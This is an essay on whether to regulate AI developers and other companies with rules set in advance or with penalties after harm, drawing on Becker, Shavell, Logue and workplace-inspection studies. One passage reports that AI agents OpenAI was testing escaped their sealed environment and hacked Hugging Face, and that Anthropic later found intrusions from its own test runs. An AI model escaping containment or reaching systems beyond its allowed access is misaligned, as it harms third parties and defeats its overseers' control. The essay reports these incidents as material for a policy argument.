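# Regulating Companies Before or After Harm: Choosing Between Rules Set in Advance and Penalties After the Fact

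## What is being chosen, and why companies respond to it

Governments have two broad ways to regulate companies whose activities can injure people, damage property or pollute the environment. Ex ante ("from before") regulation sets conditions that a company must meet whether or not anything has gone wrong, such as a fire code, a safety test or a licence. Ex post ("from after") regulation leaves the company free to act and makes it pay once harm has happened, through damages in court or a fine matched to the harm. Most countries use both, often on the same activity. For example, an American drug maker needs federal approval before it sells a new medicine, and patients whom the medicine injures can still sue. Legislators must now decide how much to require of advanced AI developers before a model causes harm, and how much to leave to the courts afterwards.

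### Three moments that "before" and "after" can refer to

A penalty is part of a sequence in which somebody writes a rule, a company breaches it, and harm then occurs or, far more often, does not. Suppose a legislature passes a law in 2027 that requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to test each model for its usefulness in cyberattacks before release. A developer skips the test in 2028, and in 2029 criminals use the model to shut down a hospital network. A fine that the regulator imposes in late 2028 comes after the breach but before the harm. Damages that the hospital wins in 2030 come after both, though the liability rule under which it sues may be older than the company. If the legislature had instead waited until 2030 to act and then fined the developer for its conduct in 2028, the rule would have come after both the conduct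 and the harm.

Writers on regulation do not always specify whether "before" and "after" refer to a company's conduct or to the harm. *In Praise of (Some) Ex Post Regulation* (Logue 2016) first describes the dispute as one over whether regulation takes effect before or after the conduct, but some pages later draws the line at the harm. The distinction usually makes no difference, but it does affect how criminal law is classified. *The Case for Regulating After Harms Occur*, the Regulatory Review's short summary of Logue's article, classifies criminal law as ex post. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell 2003) describes it as operating at every stage, since police can disarm a person who is about to shoot, and prosecutors can charge one who shot and missed.

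Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, distinguishes whether the state steps in before the act, after the act whether or not harm follows, or only after harm. A fence around a reservoir stops polluters before they act. A hotel that opens without sprinklers can be fined even if no fire breaks out, but it owes damages only after a fire causes harm. Shavell's earlier paper, *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993), sorts legal methods by timing, type of sanction, and who enforces them, and it helps to keep the three separate. Logue also separates timing from whether the government names the precaution or puts a price on the harm and lets the company choose the precaution. A pollution tax and a court award are both prices, but the company pays them at different times.

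The table sorts five common instruments, with examples that mostly follow Shavell and Logue.

| Instrument | Example | When it applies | Who picks the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Hotels must install sprinklers | From the day the rule takes force | Regulator |
| Licence | A nuclear plant may not run until an authority approves it | Before the activity starts | Company, subject to the regulator's approval |
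| Corrective tax | A factory pays a charge on each unit it makes, equal to the harm that unit is likely to do | While the activity goes on | Company |
| Fine for breach without harm | A hotel pays for operating without sprinklers, though nothing burned | After the breach | Regulator |
| Damages after harm | A builder pays a passer-by whom a load from its crane injured | After the harm | Company, though a court may judge the choice later |

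The most useful way to divide these tools is by whether they depend on harm. Only damages, and fines owed only if harm occurs, are ex post. Everything else in the table is ex ante, including the fine for a harmless breach. People tend to misclassify that fine because it is a punishment and comes after the breach, but the hotel owes it even if nobody is ever hurt. The fine is part of the safety standard, which would only be advice without it. Anyone reading an AI bill now before the US Congress can apply the same test to each clause by asking whether the developer would owe anything if nobody had been hurt.

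*Regulating after the Fact* (Issacharoff, 2007) contrasts two American agencies. The Food and Drug Administration makes manufacturers run specific tests before it will license a drug for sale. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires standard disclosures, but nobody tests or licenses a new share issue, and enforcement follows allegations of wrongdoing. Much of that enforcement is private. Issacharoff cites a study by Howell Jackson which found that, from 2000 to 2002, private class actions recovered twice as much for victims of alleged securities fraud as the commission and the Department of Justice did. Merger review falls between the two approaches. Companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and wait, but they may go ahead if the agency does not respond in time.

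Issacharoff argues more broadly that the United States stands out for regulating consequences more than entry, which outsiders mistake for not regulating at all. But after-the-fact accountability requires access to both the information that would establish liability and a tribunal that can enforce it. If either is missing, a market that is easy to enter really is unregulated.

### A penalty after harm can change conduct before it

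A company pays damages after an accident, but it decides how carefully to work beforehand, knowing the law. Logue illustrates this with a widget maker whose factory pollutes. Under a tax, the maker in effect pays the regulator as it produces each widget. Under liability, it pays only if harm follows, but it knows it may have to pay, so it has to include that cost when it plans production. "Ideally the effects are exactly the same," Logue writes. *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* (Galle 2015), the article Logue was replying to, also starts from the premise that timing would not matter with perfect information, fully rational actors and complete markets for credit and insurance. Galle and Logue disagree about how far the real world departs from those conditions, and much of the disagreement is about the expected penalty, which is the size of a penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay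 it.

So a liability law that a legislature passes today changes incentives today, even if no court awards a cent under it for ten years. A penalty that the legislature invents after the conduct cannot have deterred that conduct. It may compensate the victims, and it may warn other companies, but the company that pays it made its decisions without it. (A company might guess that a future legislature will be angry and behave better on that account. Then the guess is what deters, and the company has very little to go on in judging how large the penalty would be.)

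Despite the similar Latin, an ex post penalty is different from an "ex post facto" law, which punishes conduct that was lawful when it took place. Legal systems restrict retroactive punishment because nobody can obey a rule that does not yet exist, and because a government that could define offences afterwards could target anyone it disliked. The United States Constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights both forbid retroactive criminal punishment but leave more room for retroactive civil measures.

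"Wait until something goes wrong" can therefore describe two different policies. A government can enact liability now and collect later, which gives companies a reason to be careful before any harm occurs. Or it can enact nothing and plan to respond to a disaster, which leaves companies with only the incentives existing law provides.

### Externalities, care and the kinds of liability

The usual economic reason for regulating is an externality, a cost that a company's activity puts on people who have no say in it and are not paid for it. For example, a widget factory's smoke dirties its neighbours' air. Logue points out that the factory then spends too little on cutting the pollution from each widget, and also makes too many widgets because their price doesn't include the cost of the pollution.

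Care is whatever a company spends to make harm less likely or less severe, such as a developer paying for another month of safety testing. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) defines two rules that decide when a company must pay for harm it has caused. Under negligence, the company pays only if it took less care than the court's standard required. A delivery company whose van hits a cyclist pays if the driver was speeding, but not if the driver took every reasonable precaution. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. For example, a demolition company pays for cracking a neighbour's wall even if it laid the charge properly. Negligence is the dominant rule, and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, with the use of explosives as the standard example.

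Limited liability is a separate idea, despite the name. It means that a company's owners can lose only what they invested in it. If someone invests $1,000 in a chemical company that then poisons a river, they can lose at most $1,000, however much damage the company does.

To compare negligence with strict liability, let *x* be what a company spends on care each time it runs an activity, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm if one happens. The total cost to everybody is *x + p(x)h*, and the best level of care minimizes it. Suppose the harm is 1,000, and the chance of an accident is 10 per cent with no care, 5 per cent if the company spends 30, and 4 per cent if it spends 60. The totals are 100, 80 and 100, so the company should spend 30.

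Under either rule, the company will choose the level of care that minimizes the sum of its spending on care and the expected harm. Under strict liability it bears that whole sum, so it picks the smallest. Under negligence, if the court sets the required care at 30, the company spends exactly 30, because spending less would make it liable and spending more would bring it no benefit. But the strictly liable company bears a cost of 80 each time it runs the activity, while the company under negligence bears only 30 and leaves the remaining 50 with the victims. If each run earns 50, the company under negligence will carry on, even though the total cost of each run exceeds what it earns. Shavell shows that where only the injurer can affect the risk, both rules produce the right amount of care, but negligence produces too much of the activity.

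Under strict liability, a court also has less to decide: it must establish the harm and who caused it. Under negligence, it must also determine how much care was right and how much the company took. Determining the right level of care is close to a regulator's job of writing a standard, except that the court does it later and for one case. People who want to hold companies liable and let them find their own precautions are describing something closer to strict liability than to negligence.

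### Companies as optimizers

All of this assumes that companies respond to costs. *Corporations seem evil because we anthropomorphize them*, a Substack essay, argues that large companies respond to little else. It imagines the Coca-Cola Company as a man living on the author's street who has transactions instead of friends. He would let a sugar supplier he had used for decades go out of business if helping were unprofitable. Such a man would be an alarming neighbour, but the essay argues that this is roughly how a large company behaves, and that its indifference is no more a moral failing than a lawnmower's.

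The argument depends on competition selecting for companies that put profit first. A small company mostly reflects its founders, who are often reasonable people. Once it tries to grow in a competitive market, rivals that won't sacrifice profit for anyone can outcompete it. In a large company, procedures give employees a reason to override their own compassion, specialisation hides from them the people their work affects, and the few amoral employees tend to gain influence. Replacing the chief executive changes less than the public expects, because no chief executive of a fairly large company has absolute power over it. On this view, an appeal to conscience may sway a person, but changing a company's behaviour requires changing what is profitable. Regulation is the simplest way to do that, and customers can do it too where switching to a competitor is easy.

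The essay qualifies its case. Profit is a good guide to a company's value to the world only if all externalities are priced correctly, and a footnote calls that "a big 'if'" because pricing them is very difficult. Some companies stay under their founders' control as they grow, and others survive in niches where competition is mild. The essay extends its argument to AI companies but concedes that their market is not perfectly efficient, so it matters who runs them, though less than the incentives do. Some AI founders had the same worry about profit and, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s *Artificial Intelligence*, adopted some of the most ambitious "prosocial" forms of corporate governance, structures meant to serve more than the shareholders. Such a structure might hold under pressure, but legislators have no good way of knowing beforehand, which seems reason enough not to base the law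 on it.

The essay offers reasoning but no data, and the strong version of its claim is probably overstated. Regulation needs only the weak version, that a large company will usually take a precaution when skipping it would cost more. Even this version has complications, two of which Logue takes from Galle. First, managers' interests can differ from the company's, and managers who expect to leave before a penalty arrives have little reason to fear it, whereas even a short-sighted executive would find a tax or a direct command hard to ignore. Second, a company looking for the cheapest way to avoid a penalty may find that lobbying costs less than safety. Treating companies as optimizers therefore supports using incentives, but it does not show that later penalties are enough.

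One position is that government should require precautions in advance, because some harms are too large to pay for afterwards and some companies will not look far enough ahead. The other is that government should make companies pay for the harm they do and leave the precautions to them, because they know their own operations better than a regulator can. Few scholars hold either position without exceptions. Logue thinks that in many situations the best approach includes some of both, and finds the case for relying on liability relatively strong where companies are sophisticated, know more about their risks than the government does, and own enough to pay for the harm they might cause. The Regulatory Review's summary of Logue's argument, that society is best off when regulators punish violations after the fact, is much stronger than what Logue wrote.

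## Work out what a penalty after harm is worth to the company

A penalty after harm gives a company a reason to be careful beforehand, but the strength of that reason depends on how likely the company is to pay. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1968) assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. In his view, offenders have much the same motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. Becker wrote mostly about crimes such as burglary and car theft, but his reasoning fits a large company at least as well, because a company employs people to calculate those costs and benefits.

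In the simplest model, a company gains *g* from an offence and pays a penalty *f* with probability *q*. The expected penalty is *qf*, so a company that cares only about the average outcome will offend if *g* is larger than *qf*. For example, such a company would dump its factory's waste to save $1m if it had a 10 per cent chance of paying a $5m fine, because the expected penalty is only $500,000.

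### A $6m precaution

Suppose a company runs an activity with a 10 per cent chance of doing $100m of harm to strangers. A $6m precaution would cut the chance to 2 per cent. Expected harm would fall by $8m, from $10m to $2m, so the precaution is worth buying. Under strict liability, a company that always paid for its harm would keep the whole $8m saving, so it would buy the precaution even if no regulator required it.

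Now suppose victims collect only half the time. The company's expected damages are then $5m without the precaution and $1m with it. The precaution costs $6m but saves the company only $4m, so the company skips it, even though society would want it taken. Doubling the damages restores the original incentive.

| Damages when the company pays | Chance of paying | Expected damages without the precaution | Expected damages with it | Saving | Does the company spend $6m? |
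|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | 100% | $10m | $2m | $8m | Yes |
| $100m | 50% | $5m | $1m | $4m | No |
| $200m | 50% | $10m | $2m | $8m | Yes |
| $300m | 50% | $15m | $3m | $12m | Yes, and it would spend up to $12m |

In general, damages should equal the harm divided by the chance of paying, or *h/q*. Shavell gives this as the main justification for punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss. If damages equal only the harm, this company buys the precaution only if its chance of paying is above 75 per cent, since 75 per cent of the $8m harm is $6m, the cost of the precaution.

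Damages of slightly over $150m would also have been enough to make the company buy this precaution, but it would then turn down another that cost $7m and prevented the same $8m of harm. Setting damages at the full $200m gives the company the right incentive for every precaution it might consider, including ones the court has never heard of. At $300m, the company would spend $11m to prevent $8m of harm, or might give up an activity that was worth running. For this reason, Shavell regards punitive damages as generally harmful, except where injurers sometimes escape liability.

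A negligence rule can lead a company to take the precaution even when its chance of paying is somewhat lower. If the court treats the precaution as reasonable care, a company that buys it owes nothing if an accident still happens. The company then compares $6m with the whole $10m of expected damages from skipping the precaution, so it buys if its chance of paying is above 60 per cent. The company in the example has a 50 per cent chance of paying, so it would still skip the precaution.

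### Where the chance of paying comes from

Shavell writes that injurers may escape liability because victims can't tell who hurt them or decide that a lawsuit costs too much. A firm should therefore pay more than the harm it caused if it dumped toxic waste at night, but not if it caused the harm in plain sight.

Victims may also have commercial reasons not to sue. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the sealed environment meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, notes that instead of suing, Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage. Slabe considers this rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of its industry. Outsiders cannot tell whether Hugging Face recovered its losses privately.

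That secrecy makes *h/q* hard to apply, because nobody can count the harms that never come to light. If a court believes that companies pay half the time, but they pay only a quarter of the time, it will double the damages instead of quadrupling them. The company in the example would then save only $4m by taking the precaution, half of what it should save, and would still skip it.

Becker's model also implies that the cheapest policy on paper is to catch almost nobody and fine those few enormously, because catching offenders uses up police, inspectors and lawyers, whereas a fine only moves money from one party to another. With a 1 per cent chance of paying, the penalty for $100m of harm would be $10bn. Few companies could pay that, and a court that fined an innocent company by mistake would ruin it.

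### Managers decide and shareholders pay

Even a company that is certain to pay may skip the precaution, because the manager who decides is usually spending other people's money. Take a division head whose bonus is 1 per cent of the year's profit. Skipping the precaution adds $6m to this year's profit and $60,000 to the bonus. It also adds $8m to the damages that the company can expect, which would take $80,000 off the manager's expected bonuses if the manager were still there when the judgment arrived. If the lawsuit takes years and the manager has an even chance of having left by then, the expected loss is $40,000, and skipping pays. (The real loss would probably be smaller, since a bonus cannot fall below zero.)

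Shareholders can discourage managers from skipping precautions by holding back part of their pay for several years or by reclaiming it after a disaster. Liability gives shareholders a reason to do this. But they would first have to know that a manager had skipped a precaution, and that leaves little trace in the accounts.

Like the chance of escaping liability, delay weakens the incentive to take precautions, even where managers and shareholders want the same thing. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, $8m payable in six years is worth slightly less than $6m today. A company with perfectly loyal managers would therefore also skip the precaution, unless courts added interest to the award.

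### When a fine becomes a price

Some critics objected that fines let people buy offences as they would buy bread. Becker replied that every punishment is a price, and that six months in jail might be the price of stealing a car. On this view, there is nothing wrong with a company paying a fine and carrying on, provided the fine covers the harm, because the company must then be gaining more than everyone else loses. If an activity always does more harm than good, the penalty should exceed any possible gain, so that the activity is never worth doing.

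Other economists have worried that charging for bad behaviour makes it more acceptable. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, which Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000. Six centres began fining parents who collected their children late, and the other four did not. According to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's *A Fine Is A Price*, lateness rose at the centres with fines and stayed high after the fines were dropped. The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, but once there was a fine, they felt they were paying for a service.

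That study tested parents rather than companies, and later tests have not always reproduced its result. *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019) suggests why the result might vary. Participants received money for accepting a contract to do a tedious task. Those who broke the contract kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Requiring them to pay the partner for breach did not change average performance, because selfish participants broke the contract less often now that breach cost them money, while considerate participants broke it more often. When the payment went to the experimenters instead, so that it looked like a punishment, considerate participants kept to the contract more.

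If large companies behave like the selfish participants, fines will deter them, and the main danger is that a fine will be too low. But not all of their employees are selfish, and an engineer who would have delayed a release out of conscience might approve it once the legal department has put a figure on the risk. This is a guess based on a laboratory task, so a legislature would be unwise to give up fines because of it.

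### Punishing the company or its officers

Penalties on the company have practical advantages over penalties on individual employees. Shavell points out that an employer usually knows more about the dangers than its employees do, and can train them, buy safer equipment or keep them away from a job. It also has more money than they do. Victims also don't have to work out which employee was at fault, which is difficult in a large organisation.

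A penalty on an officer more directly deters a manager who expects to leave, because a criminal charge can follow a person into retirement. Prison can also deter people whom damages cannot, as Shavell notes. An employer cannot serve an officer's prison sentence, but a company that is free to reimburse its officers can bear their fines for them.

The chance of punishment still matters. In the running example, skipping the precaution raises the chance of harm by 8 percentage points. If prosecutors convict the responsible manager after one such disaster in ten, skipping it raises the manager's risk of conviction by 0.8 percentage points. To outweigh a $60,000 bonus, a conviction would have to be as bad for the manager as losing $7.5m. A long prison sentence might be, but few managers could pay a fine of that size. Becker adds that people with high earnings have more reason to spend heavily on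 lawyers when they face prison, which lowers the chance of conviction. Officers may also become too cautious, since they would bear the whole punishment but receive only a small part of what a risky project earns.

Slabe, a former policy adviser in Australia, led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences there. Where negligence causes a death at work, employers face fines in the tens of millions and officers up to 25 years in prison. Slabe's proposal for AI, published in August 2026, targets the company. American and English courts can already convict companies, but only if they can attribute to the company the conduct of a human being with a guilty mind. An AI agent is neither an employee nor a senior manager, so Slabe argues that no existing offence squarely fits what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

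Under the proposed offence, prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a threshold set by statute, and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. They would not need to show that the AI, or anybody at the company, intended the harm. Using a model internally, including to test it, would count as deployment. The company would escape conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. The offence is modelled on a 2023 British law that makes large organisations guilty when someone acting for them commits fraud for their benefit, unless they had reasonable procedures to prevent it.

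One rival proposal, from Mihailis Diamantis, is for courts to treat a company's AI as if it were an employee. Slabe objects that the quality of the company's safeguards would then have no bearing on its guilt, and that courts would have to infer a state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, which may be hard to prove. Another, from Gabriel Weil, is to make developers strictly liable in civil law. Slabe has some sympathy with this, especially as a way of compensating victims, but argues that damages only move money and do not condemn anyone. A criminal court could also order a company to withdraw a model or to build a compliance programme under supervision. The contract experiment slightly supports the point about condemnation, since considerate participants responded better to a punishment than to a payment for breach.

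One objection is that the threat of conviction would discourage useful work. Slabe agrees that this would be a serious problem under strict criminal liability, and includes the defence of reasonable precautions for that reason. Slabe thinks a responsible lab "would have little to worry about". In Shavell's analysis of mistakes by courts, however, a company tends to take more care than is worthwhile, as a margin of safety, when a court may underestimate how much it took. AI developers would have a particular reason to do this, because they would carry the burden of proof and nobody has yet settled what precautions are reasonable for a frontier model.

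Slabe concedes that offences of this kind rarely lead to convictions, and says the purpose is to change how the industry behaves. A rare conviction can do that only if it is very costly, as it might be for a developer that sells to hospitals and governments. But shareholders would still bear the fine. Slabe cites two Supreme Court cases, from 1943 and 1975, in which senior officers were guilty of violations they had neither committed nor known about, though an officer who was powerless to prevent the violation had a defence. The AI proposal uses the reasoning of those cases but does not extend it to AI executives, so a manager who planned to leave before any trial would have less to fear than the company.

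### Discounts for companies that report themselves

After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own test runs and at first disclosed three intrusions it had not noticed before. A company that fears penalties has a reason not to look for such incidents. Suppose a company that causes $100m of harm has a 50 per cent chance of having to pay, so damages are set at $200m to make it pay $100m on average. If internal audits raised that chance to 80 per cent, the company would pay $160m on average, $60m more than if it had not investigated.

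The legal scholars Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman pointed out in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997) that a company that polices its employees deters some offences but also uncovers others, for which it must then pay. If the second effect is larger, a strict penalty can discourage the policing that the law is meant to encourage. They proposed making part of the penalty depend on the company's own conduct, so that it pays less if it monitors its staff, reports what it finds and cooperates with investigators.

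The example shows how large the discount should be. A company that stays silent about a harm has a one-in-two chance of paying $200m, so it will come forward only if reporting costs it no more than $100m. This limit equals the size of the harm whatever the chance of detection is, because *q* multiplied by *h/q* is always *h*. A company that reports itself should therefore pay for the harm it did, and a company that hides the harm should pay the larger, multiplied amount if it is caught. This preserves the company's incentive to prevent the harm, and the court needs to estimate the chance of detection only for companies that kept quiet.

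A larger discount would encourage more reporting but weaken the incentive to take precautions. If a company that reported itself paid only $20m, the $6m precaution would save just $1.6m in expected payments, so the cheapest plan would be to skip the precaution and report itself promptly.

### What studies of companies have found

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 265 studies of whether legal action prevents corporate crime. The studies differed so much that the review averaged their results separately by type. Of the 25 average effects, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant and none was large. Punitive sanctions alone had no consistent effect. Across ten sets of results on companies, for example, the average correlation between punishment and lower offending was 0.08, which could easily have arisen by chance.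 Combinations of different measures did slightly better, with significant average correlations of about 0.1 for both individuals and companies.

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up by much the same team, used 80 effects from 58 studies and reached similar conclusions. Combined measures had a consistent deterrent effect. Among single measures, only regulatory policy, which includes inspections, had a significant effect on companies, and that result varied with the type of study.

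The reviews do not establish that penalties don't work, because most of the averages came from fewer than ten studies and most of the studies could not separate cause from coincidence. They also cover only penalties that governments have actually imposed, so they leave open what a penalty of *h/q* would do. Simpson and colleagues note that corporate offenders usually face a low risk of detection and that fines are often smaller than the harm. Becker's model predicts weak deterrence under those conditions. The reviews do give a reason to doubt any promise that a new fine will change an industry by itself.

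Better evidence exists on inspections, because regulators have sometimes chosen workplaces by lottery. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state safety agency had picked at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Inspections cut injuries by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent, though the margins of error were wide, and the true fall in injuries could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 18 per cent. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) said the team had used insurance claims instead of employers' own injury logs because inspectors often make companies keep fuller logs, which can make injuries appear to rise. The improvement seemed to last at least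 five years.

A larger trial found a smaller effect. Between 2001 and 2010 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used lotteries to choose which especially dangerous workplaces to inspect, and the same three researchers later followed 13,251 of these workplaces. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports that serious injuries fell by 3 per cent at the workplaces OSHA selected and by 4 per cent at those it visited. The result fell just short of statistical significance, but inspectors also visited about a quarter of the comparison workplaces within three years, which would hide part of the effect. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate that each inspection in the same programme reduced serious injuries by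 9 per cent over five years. They also estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better.

These trials measure what happens at a workplace after an inspector visits. Levine told Congress that the Californian study could not measure how the threat of inspection affects other workplaces, and Becker's model is about that threat. Inspectors also give advice and draw attention to hazards. Levine estimated that each inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years, using an insurer's survey to estimate the indirect costs of injuries. If that is even roughly right, some employers had been neglecting precautions that were in their own interest, and they needed information as much as a penalty. But the Californian workplaces were small, with 34 employees on average, and a frontier developer is less likely to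 need an inspector to point out its hazards.

In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) studies the threat itself. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about workplaces whose penalties passed a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Workplaces just above and just below the cutoff were much alike, so Johnson could compare what happened to their neighbours. According to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), other companies within about three miles had 73 per cent fewer violations after a press release. Johnson calculates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

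Fear of the fine is unlikely to explain a response of that size. OSHA oversees about 8 million workplaces and, even with help from state agencies, can visit fewer than 1 per cent of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). A 1 per cent chance of a $40,000 fine is an expected fine of $400, although the chance is higher at dangerous workplaces because about half of inspections follow complaints or accidents. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were more worried about their workers, who could use bad publicity to make demands. Companies improved after a press release where unions were strong, but not where they were weak. Johnson's 2022 presentation of the study adds that the effect was larger in areas with robust local newspapers. Publicity therefore seems to work when somebody who reads it can punish the company. For an AI developer, that might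 be a large customer or an employee with other job offers, though nobody has run a comparable study on AI developers.

### Certainty of detection against size of penalty

In Becker's model, a company that cares only about its average loss responds equally to a 10 per cent rise in the chance of paying a penalty and a 10 per cent rise in the size of the penalty. Judges have long believed that the chance matters more. Becker showed that this would be true of offenders who enjoy risk, but that the size matters more to people who dislike risk. A cautious chief executive might well worry more about a small chance of ruin than about a regular fine. The theory therefore does not settle whether chance or size matters more to companies.

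There are practical reasons to raise the chance that a company pays rather than the size of the penalty. A very large penalty may exceed what the company owns, may arrive after the managers responsible have left, and has to be set by guessing how many offenders escape. Raising the chance of paying avoids these problems. In the running example, raising it from 50 to 80 per cent increases the saving from the precaution to $6.4m, so the company buys the precaution without any increase in damages. The evidence also leans this way, since randomised trials support inspections and no comparable trial supports heavier fines. But most of that evidence comes from workplace safety, where the fines were modest, so it cannot show that a penalty large enough to threaten a developer's survival would fail.

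Making penalties more certain also costs money, and much of that certainty depends on duties that apply before anyone is hurt. Courts are more likely to trace harm to a company that has to keep records, admit inspectors and report incidents. According to an analysis that Slabe cites, the new American state laws on AI arguably did not require anyone to report the attack on Hugging Face. A legislature that prefers penalties after harm may therefore still need some rules in advance, because without them companies will pay too few of the penalties.

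## Find the harms that no later penalty can cover

Better detection makes a later penalty more certain, but for some harms certainty is not enough. The company may be unable to pay even if every victim wins, or the harm may never reach a court. A legislator can look for such harms by asking four questions about each serious accident or misuse that an activity might lead to:

1. Can the company pay for the harm?
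2. Can the victims trace it to the company?
3. Will anyone sue in time?
4. Will courts still function afterwards?

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four factors for choosing between liability and regulation, including the injurer's inability to pay and the chance that the injurer is never sued. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, note that writers had used "judgment proof injurer" (one who cannot pay) and "disappearing defendant" (one who escapes suit) as synonyms, and propose distinguishing them.

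The difference matters because the *h/q* formula can make up for companies sometimes escaping liability, but not for their being unable to pay. If victims will struggle to trace the harm or sue in time, larger damages or better records may solve the problem, provided the company can pay. If it can't pay, or if no court would be left to order it to, raising the damages will not make it more careful.

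### What a company does when it cannot pay in full

A judgment-proof company is one that can't pay the full damages a court could award. Shavell (1986) set out the standard model in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Somebody with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of damage can lose only $30,000, so they take no more care than if the damage were $30,000. Shavell's corporate example is an electric utility with $100m in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on safety.

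The company in the earlier example has a 10 per cent chance of doing $100m of harm, or 2 per cent if it buys the $6m precaution. This time every victim sues and wins, but the company is worth only $60m. It expects to pay $6m in damages without the precaution (10 per cent of $60m) and $1.2m with it. The precaution saves the company $4.8m, less than its $6m price, so the company skips it even though it would prevent $8m of expected harm. Doubling the damages to $200m has no effect, because the victims can still collect only $60m. The precaution would pay for itself only if the company were worth more than $75m.

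Those figures assume strict liability. Shavell shows that the problem is milder under negligence, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. A company worth $60m would then compare the $6m cost of the precaution with the full $6m it expects to lose by skipping it, and would have no reason to prefer either choice. It would buy the precaution if it were worth any more, but would still skip it if it were worth less. Negligence also helps only with precautions that the court knows to require.

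Limited wealth distorts other decisions as well. Suppose a different precaution would cut the harm from $100m to $70m without preventing the accident. It is worth nothing to this company, which loses $60m either way. The company will also run activities that it should give up. Even with the $6m precaution, the activity costs society $8m each time, because $2m of expected harm remains. The company can skip the precaution and face an expected loss of only $6m, so it will go ahead if it earns $7m.

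The company also has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Without the precaution, full cover at a fair price would cost $10m, and $4m of that would pay for harm that its victims would otherwise bear. This is one argument for making insurance or a bond compulsory.

### The law decides how much of a company victims can reach

If the $60m company belongs to a parent worth $10bn, limited liability usually keeps the parent's other assets out of the victims' reach. A rich group can therefore make its most dangerous business judgment-proof by keeping it in a separate company with few assets. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make the parent pay, but mostly when the parent has abused the arrangement, for example to commit fraud.

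Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied what happened when American parent companies became better protected from such claims. Superfund, the US law on toxic waste sites, makes polluters pay for cleanup after the fact. A cleanup costs $43m on average, and some cost far more. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) claimed $4.8bn from Lyondell Chemical, for example, but Lyondell filed for bankruptcy and the agency recovered only a fraction.

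Until 1998, federal courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay to clean up an insolvent subsidiary's polluted site. Courts in some regions held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or could have, while courts in others required the EPA to pierce the corporate veil. The Supreme Court settled the matter in *United States v. Bestfoods*, relying on the "bedrock principle" that a parent is not liable for its subsidiary's acts (quoted in FindLaw's *Supreme Court Issues Major Decision Limiting Liability of Corporate Parents Under CERCLA*). A parent now pays only if a court pierces the veil or if the parent itself ran the polluting operations.

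The ruling gave new protection to the parents of about half the plants in the study and changed little for the rest, which were in regions that already had the narrow rule. Akey and Appel compared the two groups from 1994 to 2003, using EPA data on the plants of 6,953 parent companies. In the five years after the ruling, the plants with newly protected parents released 5 to 9 per cent more toxic waste into the ground, relative to the others. They also made 15 to 17 per cent fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes. Output and employment did not measurably change, so the extra waste seems to have come from weaker precautions rather than more production. The effect appeared mainly in the less solvent subsidiaries, as Shavell's model predicts. Around the time of the oral arguments, shares in the parents with the most at stake gained about 1 per cent more than the market's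 movements would explain.

The data are imperfect because plants report their own emissions, although the EPA audits them and can punish false reports. Nearly 85 per cent of the records show no ground pollution, so the average depends on the remaining minority. Another federal law kept regulating waste at working sites throughout, so the study measures the effect of weaker liability while advance rules stay in force. The effect might be larger where no such rules exist. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that companies take fewer precautions when somebody else will bear the loss, and it comes from ordinary manufacturers, most of them far from bankruptcy.

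### Asbestos and harm that arrives decades later

Asbestos can cause mesothelioma, a cancer that typically appears 20 to 50 years after someone inhales the fibres. Doctors had linked asbestos dust to lung disease by the 1930s, but American workers did not win their first landmark case against the manufacturers until 1973. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, counted about 730,000 people who had filed claims in the United States by the end of 2002. Defendants and their insurers had spent about $70bn, and claimants had kept roughly 42 cents of each dollar after legal fees and other costs. More than 70 of the defendant companies had gone bankrupt by 2004.

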